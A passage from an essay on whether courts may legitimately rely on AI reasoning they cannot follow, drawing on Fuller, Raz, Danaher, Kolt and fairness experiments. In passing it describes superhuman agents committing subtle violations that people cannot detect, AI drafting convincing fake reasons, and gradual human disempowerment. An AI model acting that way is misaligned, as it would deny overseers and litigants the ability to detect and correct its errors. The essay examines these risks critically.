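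Sometimes the reasons a court gives would support the opposite result equally well. For example, a judge might write that the agent had to weigh grid stability against the needs of vulnerable customers, and that its choice was reasonable in all the circumstances. The passage would be just as convincing if "reasonable" were changed to "unreasonable".

Readers should also be suspicious if the judge names no test that could have failed. For example, a judge could call the agent widely used and well regarded no matter what the reruns had shown. The sample paragraph, by contrast, states which result would have defeated that part of the claim.

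These signs do not prove that a judge failed to think. Judges use standard wording for routine orders, and an honest value judgement can often go either way. The sample's ruling on medical equipment could also have gone the other way, but it at least states the risk that more homes might lose power.

Checking for the signs can also miss a skilful fake. An AI system can easily draft reasons with precise figures and a test that sounds as if it might have failed. The only way to find out whether anyone ran the test is to look at its records, so the judge should identify those records and let the losing side see them.

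## Whether such judgments are legitimate

A judge who admits what the court could not understand still orders the loser to pay, and officials enforce the order. The loser can reasonably ask what gives the court the right to do this. Legitimacy can mean an institution's moral right to rule (the normative sense) or people's acceptance of that right (the sociological sense). A court can have one without the other. People may accept a corrupt court because they don't know about the bribes, or reject a fair one because it ruled against a popular politician. Showing that a court has the right to rule therefore takes more than a survey, and a philosophical argument for that right does not show that anyone will obey the court.

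### Fuller on taking part through argument

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argues that courts differ from other ways of settling disputes in how the affected people take part. The parties to a lawsuit present proofs and reasoned arguments, whereas people take part in an election by voting. An impartial judge is not enough to make a process adjudication, because a livestock judge at an agricultural fair is also impartial but need not hear arguments from the animals' owners.

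Since argument is the parties' only way of taking part, Fuller expects a rationality from courts that he does not expect from voters or traders. If a court's decision does not even pretend to be rational, "the whole proceeding becomes a farce". For a court that cannot evaluate its cases, the argument would run like this:

1. A court adjudicates an issue only if the parties can take part through proofs and reasoned arguments.
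2. Taking part in this way means something only if a good argument can change the decision because it is good.
3. If a court cannot tell good arguments from bad ones on an issue, a good argument cannot change its decision in that way.
4. Such a court is therefore not adjudicating that issue.

If Brewer is right that judges choose between experts arbitrarily, the third premise describes many ordinary trials. But the argument applies to individual issues, not to whole cases. Both sides can argue about whether the reruns used the right temperature, and a good argument can persuade the judge, even though nobody can argue usefully about what went on inside the grid agent. The finding about the sensor therefore passes Fuller's test. If the judge had accepted the answer of an untested forensic program, the developer would have been in the same position as the owner of the cow.

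*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) concludes that if machines cannot respond to reasons, automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms. People can partly test whether an AI judge responds to reasons. It should change its decision when a party adds an important fact and keep it when a lawyer only rewords the brief. The version of ChatGPT that Choi tested changed its answers when only the wording changed.

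Fuller also thought that some problems do not suit courts even when the judge understands every argument. He called these problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. In one of his examples, a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a particular crossing. If that crossing is no different from the others on the line, the railway may have to build underpasses at all of them, and blasting accidents might kill more people than the underpasses save.

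A ruling that the operator should have protected streets with medical equipment has the same structure. Protecting those streets means cutting power elsewhere, and the people who would lose it are not in court. Fuller thought management or contract suited strongly polycentric problems better, which here suggests a regulator that can plan for the whole grid. But he also saw that nearly every lawsuit has a few such effects, and that courts can cope if they will revise precedents when new problems appear. A court can therefore decide the family's claim, but an appeal court that sets a rule for all operators should expect to adjust it.

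### Raz on following a better judge

Joseph Raz's theory of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is more favourable to opaque systems. Raz thinks authorities exist to serve the people under them, which leads to the following argument:

1. People already have reasons to act in certain ways, including moral reasons, such as a reason to compensate those they have wrongly harmed.
2. An authority is normally justified if people comply with those reasons better by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement.
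3. A reliable system could help people in this way even if nobody understood it.
4. Such a system could therefore have authority.

Raz holds that an authority's instruction replaces a person's own assessment instead of being one more thing to consider. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system is right about who owes what in 90 of 100 yes-or-no disputes, and that one of the parties would be right in 70. If that party obeys the system only when they agree with it, they are following their own judgement and will still be right in only 70 cases. To benefit from the system, they have to obey it even when they think it is wrong.

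Raz's theory limits authority to particular people and subjects, so a system that excels at finding faults in power grids has no authority over child custody. Raz also thought that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. He had individuals in mind, but a community might say the same about how much danger a few people should face to keep the power on for everyone else.

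The third premise is also hard to establish for such questions, because no test can show how often a system is right about what was reasonable. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz added that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority over them. An excellent system would not qualify if people had no way to know it was excellent, so a court that relies on a system should publish its test results.

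Raz also distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. Suppose someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and the total is a whole number. The total may be only slightly wrong, but anyone can see the mistake at once. Another total might be wrong by thousands, and nobody would notice without redoing the sum. Similarly, without understanding a program, a judge could reject its finding that the agent had cut more power from Mill than Mill was using. But the judge could easily miss a much more serious mistake that produced a plausible figure. Raz left open whether people must obey instructions that are clearly wrong.

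### Danaher on good results that nobody can follow

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that good results are not enough. An algocracy, in his sense, is a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. His argument is short:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces their ability to do either.
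3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both the procedure and its results. If only results counted, a court could legitimately treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its decisions more accurate. If only procedure counted, a respectful process could be legitimate even if it clearly led to terrible decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm stores each item wherever there is free shelf space. Unrelated products end up side by side, and the workers know why the system exists but cannot find anything without it. He fears that public decisions could become like this through a series of sensible steps.

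Danaher says people must be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses, though they need not follow every detail. Knowing that a tax program picks out likely evaders, for example, is not enough. A judgment based on the grid reruns comes fairly close to this standard, because the developer can learn from it which factor mattered and how to dispute it. An AI judge that merely announced that the operator had acted reasonably would fall far short.

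Danaher does not conclude that governments should get rid of opaque systems. He mentions smart electricity grids, which can make better use of renewable energy, and notes that carefully designed algorithms might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He thinks a society may have to give up some understanding to get these benefits, and he doubts it can find a satisfactory way to keep both.

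Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. Volkov also argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those constraints in the relevant sense. The first point is persuasive, since nobody would have a serious complaint about an opaque program that only assigned courtrooms. The second matters less for courts, because even if an AI system owes the family nothing, the court that uses it still owes them a fair hearing and cannot escape that duty by delegating the work.

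### Whether it matters that somebody could understand

A more basic reply to Danaher is that citizens have never understood most of the law or the evidence used against them. Few defendants could explain the hearsay rule or check a DNA calculation, yet most people do not think this makes every conviction illegitimate. Danaher answers that deference to experts is a compromise people should overcome if they can, and that data-mining technology may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. This may be true, but it does not explain what an AI system that nobody understands would add to the problem.

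The case of Sally Clark gives a better answer. In 1999, an English jury convicted her of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician had testified that the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring the chance of one such death, 1 in 8,543, which is valid only if the two deaths are independent. They may well not be, because brothers share genes and a home. Clark's first appeal failed, and in 2001 the Royal Statistical Society publicly explained the mistake. The Court of Appeal freed her in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed some test results, but it also criticised the figure.

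Clark could benefit from this without being a statistician, but only because statisticians who did not work for the prosecution could follow the calculation and were willing to say it was wrong. If nobody can follow a system's reasoning, people lose this protection. Testing can replace part of it, but a test mostly finds the kinds of flaw it was designed to find, while someone reading an argument may notice a flaw nobody had suspected.

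It therefore matters that somebody could understand the reasoning, even if the parties cannot, and it matters whom that person works for. If only the developer's engineers understood the grid agent, the family would still have to take its opponent's word.

### Law that people cannot know or obey

So far, people have been able to read the law itself, but that may change too. Kolt notes that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates has indicated it plans to do so nationally, and that the US Department of Transportation is reportedly planning something similar. He suggests that if very capable AI systems wrote and interpreted law on a large scale, that law could violate several of the conditions for the rule of law that both Fuller and Raz described.

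The law might change too fast for people to know what it was at a given time, which would undermine its stability. AI judges might reason in a form that no human could decipher, so people could not learn from their opinions how to act in the future. The law might also demand the impossible. Kolt imagines a standard of care that requires people to guard against an unfathomable number of risks, which an AI system might manage but a human could not. Rules that adapted in real time would not be general or public, and Kolt thinks they would be arbitrary power rather than law.

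Suppose that every five minutes an AI regulator rewrote the order in which districts lose power. Even if each version were better than the last, a resident on a ventilator could not find out in the morning whether their street would be protected that night, and a court would later have to work out which version had applied when the power was cut.

A rule can change quickly and still be legitimate. Variable speed limits on motorways change by the minute, and drivers can obey them because signs display the current limit. The grid regulator could similarly vary the figures within a published policy, such as a rule that streets with registered medical equipment always lose power last. Kolt also mentions that AI systems could make laws more consistent, which might strengthen the rule of law. His objections are strongest when the principle itself changes or nobody can see the current version of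 the rule.

Officials now miss most minor offences, but AI systems might detect and punish every one. Kolt thinks this would make it harder to resist unjust laws through civil disobedience, or even to challenge a law in court before being punished under it.

### Kulveit's warning about disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose control of their institutions without AI suddenly seizing power. Kolt quotes their statement that the legal system could become "not just complex but incomprehensible to humans", so that people could no longer take part in it as autonomous agents. He calls this danger legal disempowerment.

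A court might start using AI to summarise long briefs, and lawyers might respond by having AI write longer ones. Judges might let AI draft their opinions, which would then cite thousands of other opinions drafted in the same way. Each step would save someone money, but eventually a person who wanted to argue a case without AI would have no chance. Kulveit and his colleagues also argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. A court has to keep its procedures understandable to clerks, lawyers and jurors only while it depends on them.

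Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI is already beginning to exercise a form of power that is neither legal nor illegal, because AI systems are not legal persons and the threat of punishment does not motivate them. The Munich ruling that Google was responsible for its system's words is a good reason to doubt this as a general claim. Veitch's argument is more convincing for agents that run on a blockchain and control their own money. If such an agent caused a death and nobody could identify its operator, a court might understand exactly what had happened but have no one it could order to pay compensation.

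### AI advocates and agents that obey the law

One answer to legal disempowerment is to give ordinary people capable AI systems of their own. Kolt cites a 2025 paper in which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues call for "agent advocates", which would work for their users instead of for technology platforms. Such an advocate could read ten million log entries for the grid family and explain in plain language what the developer's experts were claiming. With such help, the many people who now go to court without a lawyer might understand more of their own cases.

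Danaher found three defects in private AI assistants. The benefits of data analysis go mainly to those who control large amounts of data. Most people cannot build an assistant, so they depend on whoever does. They may also simply do what the assistant tells them. Danaher pointed out that top-ranked chess players could be at a disadvantage when they teamed up with a computer, because they were too inclined to second-guess it.

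The first defect is serious, but courts can reduce it by ordering the developer to hand over its records. The second also applies to human lawyers, whom few clients can train or check. Clients rely on lawyers partly because they have duties of loyalty and confidentiality, and legislatures could impose similar duties on companies that supply AI advocates. The family should not have to use an advocate supplied by the developer it is suing.

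Deference is harder to prevent, but some of the family's most important decisions require no technical knowledge. The family can decide whether they want money, an apology or a change in how the operator cuts power, and whether to accept a settlement that would keep the evidence secret. An advocate that asked them about these decisions would leave them more in control than one that only tried to win.

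The other answer is to build AI agents that obey the law without a court having to make them. O'Keefe and his colleagues propose this in their article on law-following AI, arguing that agents should refuse illegal instructions as a decent employee would. Kolt explains the appeal by contrasting two theories of why people obey the law. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the way to understand law was to imagine a bad man who cares only about the penalty. H. L. A. Hart thought that in a healthy legal system people also treat the law as a standard for judging their own conduct. An agent that treated the law as Hart describes might respect the purpose of a rule even when it could get away with breaking it.

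Kolt reports that telling an agent to comply with the law sometimes improves its behaviour in tests. He doubts that such methods will be enough for superhuman agents, which might avoid obvious violations while committing subtle ones that people cannot detect.

A more basic difficulty is that AI systems are starting to help write the rules that govern them. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, lists several Claude models among its authors. If AI systems also wrote the criminal code, an agent's perfect obedience would not protect anyone from bad laws. Law-following agents would spare courts many cases, but they support human control only as long as people decide what the law is.

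### How fair people think AI judges are

Experiments can test whether people would accept judgments from an AI system. Chen and colleagues ran two with American participants. Each person read a story in which a man called John Smith was refused bail, a lighter sentence or a refund for a damaged camera. The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to understand. Participants then rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each change affected the average rating.

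| Change to the story | 2020: 1,710 people, all three disputes | 2021: 5,086 people, bail only |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The reasoning is easy to understand | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People thought the algorithm less fair than a human judge, but a hearing and an understandable decision improved its perceived fairness about as much as they improved a human judge's. In the second experiment, the gains from these two features add up to 0.582, almost exactly the amount by which using an algorithm lowered perceived fairness. Chen and colleagues therefore found no significant difference between an algorithm with both features and a human judge with neither. People still rated a human judge with both features fairest.

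They also examined why people preferred the human. The belief that algorithms are less accurate accounted for about 29 per cent of the gap, and the belief that they are less thorough for about 27 per cent. Whether John felt he had been able to speak accounted for only 2 per cent. These percentages rest on strong assumptions that the data cannot confirm. If they are roughly right, the gap may shrink as people come to believe that AI systems are accurate.

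Explanations have a similar effect outside the courts. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested 4,250 people in Germany on decisions about moving a refugee, allocating a nursery place and admitting a student to a master's course. Participants saw either the decision alone or the decision with an empty statement that it followed the applicable regulations, the general criteria, or reasons specific to the case. The case-specific reasons raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between them.

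In both studies, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves or just told participants that the algorithm was easy to understand. This weakness matters a great deal for opaque reasoning, because a false explanation would presumably have raised the ratings just as much if it sounded equally good. A court could therefore make its AI system more popular without making its explanations more faithful.

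The newest study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), shows that a human reviewer can have the same effect. The researchers asked 7,651 people about decisions by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Adding the reviewer eliminated the fairness gap overall, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes people accept a seriously flawed system. A court could gain public acceptance cheaply by hiring someone to sign the decisions, even if this did nothing to reduce mistakes.

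### Trial by ordeal

When a court in medieval Europe could not otherwise decide a serious accusation, it might order the accused to carry a hot iron that a priest had blessed. After about three days, officials unwrapped the hand and judged the accused innocent if the wound was clean or guilty if it was festering. Many people accepted this procedure. They understood what the result meant and believed that God had produced it, but no one claimed to follow God's reasoning.

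The ordeal may even have been fairly accurate. The economist Peter Leeson argues in *Ordeals* (2012) that guilty believers would rather confess or settle than face God's judgement. Those who chose the iron were therefore mostly innocent, and priests could let it cool. By Leeson's count, the accused passed 130 of the 208 completed ordeals in a Hungarian register from the early thirteenth century. If this theory is right, the procedure worked only because people misunderstood it. Whether or not it is right, someone whose hand festered had no grounds for disputing the result and no one to appeal to.

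The ordeal declined after the Church withdrew its support. In 1215, the Fourth Lateran Council, a meeting of church leaders in Rome, forbade priests to bless the iron. English courts had relied on the ordeal for serious crimes and had no replacement. In 1219, the government told its judges to imprison the most dangerous suspects for the time being and to use their discretion. Over the following years, the courts turned increasingly to juries.

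### Questions to ask about an institution

Someone who wants to know whether a court or agency may rightly rely on reasoning it cannot follow could start with these questions.

- **Who can contest the result?** The people affected should hear about the decision in time, see the records and be able to afford help from somebody independent of the institution. It is also worth asking how many challenges succeeded last year. If none did, the system may be perfect, but it is more likely that the challenges are a formality.
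- **Who can correct it?** Some person must have the power to change the decision and to reopen others affected by the same fault. The Houston teachers could not count on this.
- **Who sets the values?** Somebody should be able to say who decided how much a dark street in Mill counts against one in Harbour, and whether the public can replace those people. If the system learned the weights from old decisions, an accountable body should at least have examined and adopted them.
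- **Who can withdraw the delegation?** A legal power to switch the system off is worth little if no one is left who can do the work. A court could check this by having human judges decide a random share of cases without the system every year. If they no longer can, the court has lost the ability to change its mind about the system, however well it scores on the other questions.
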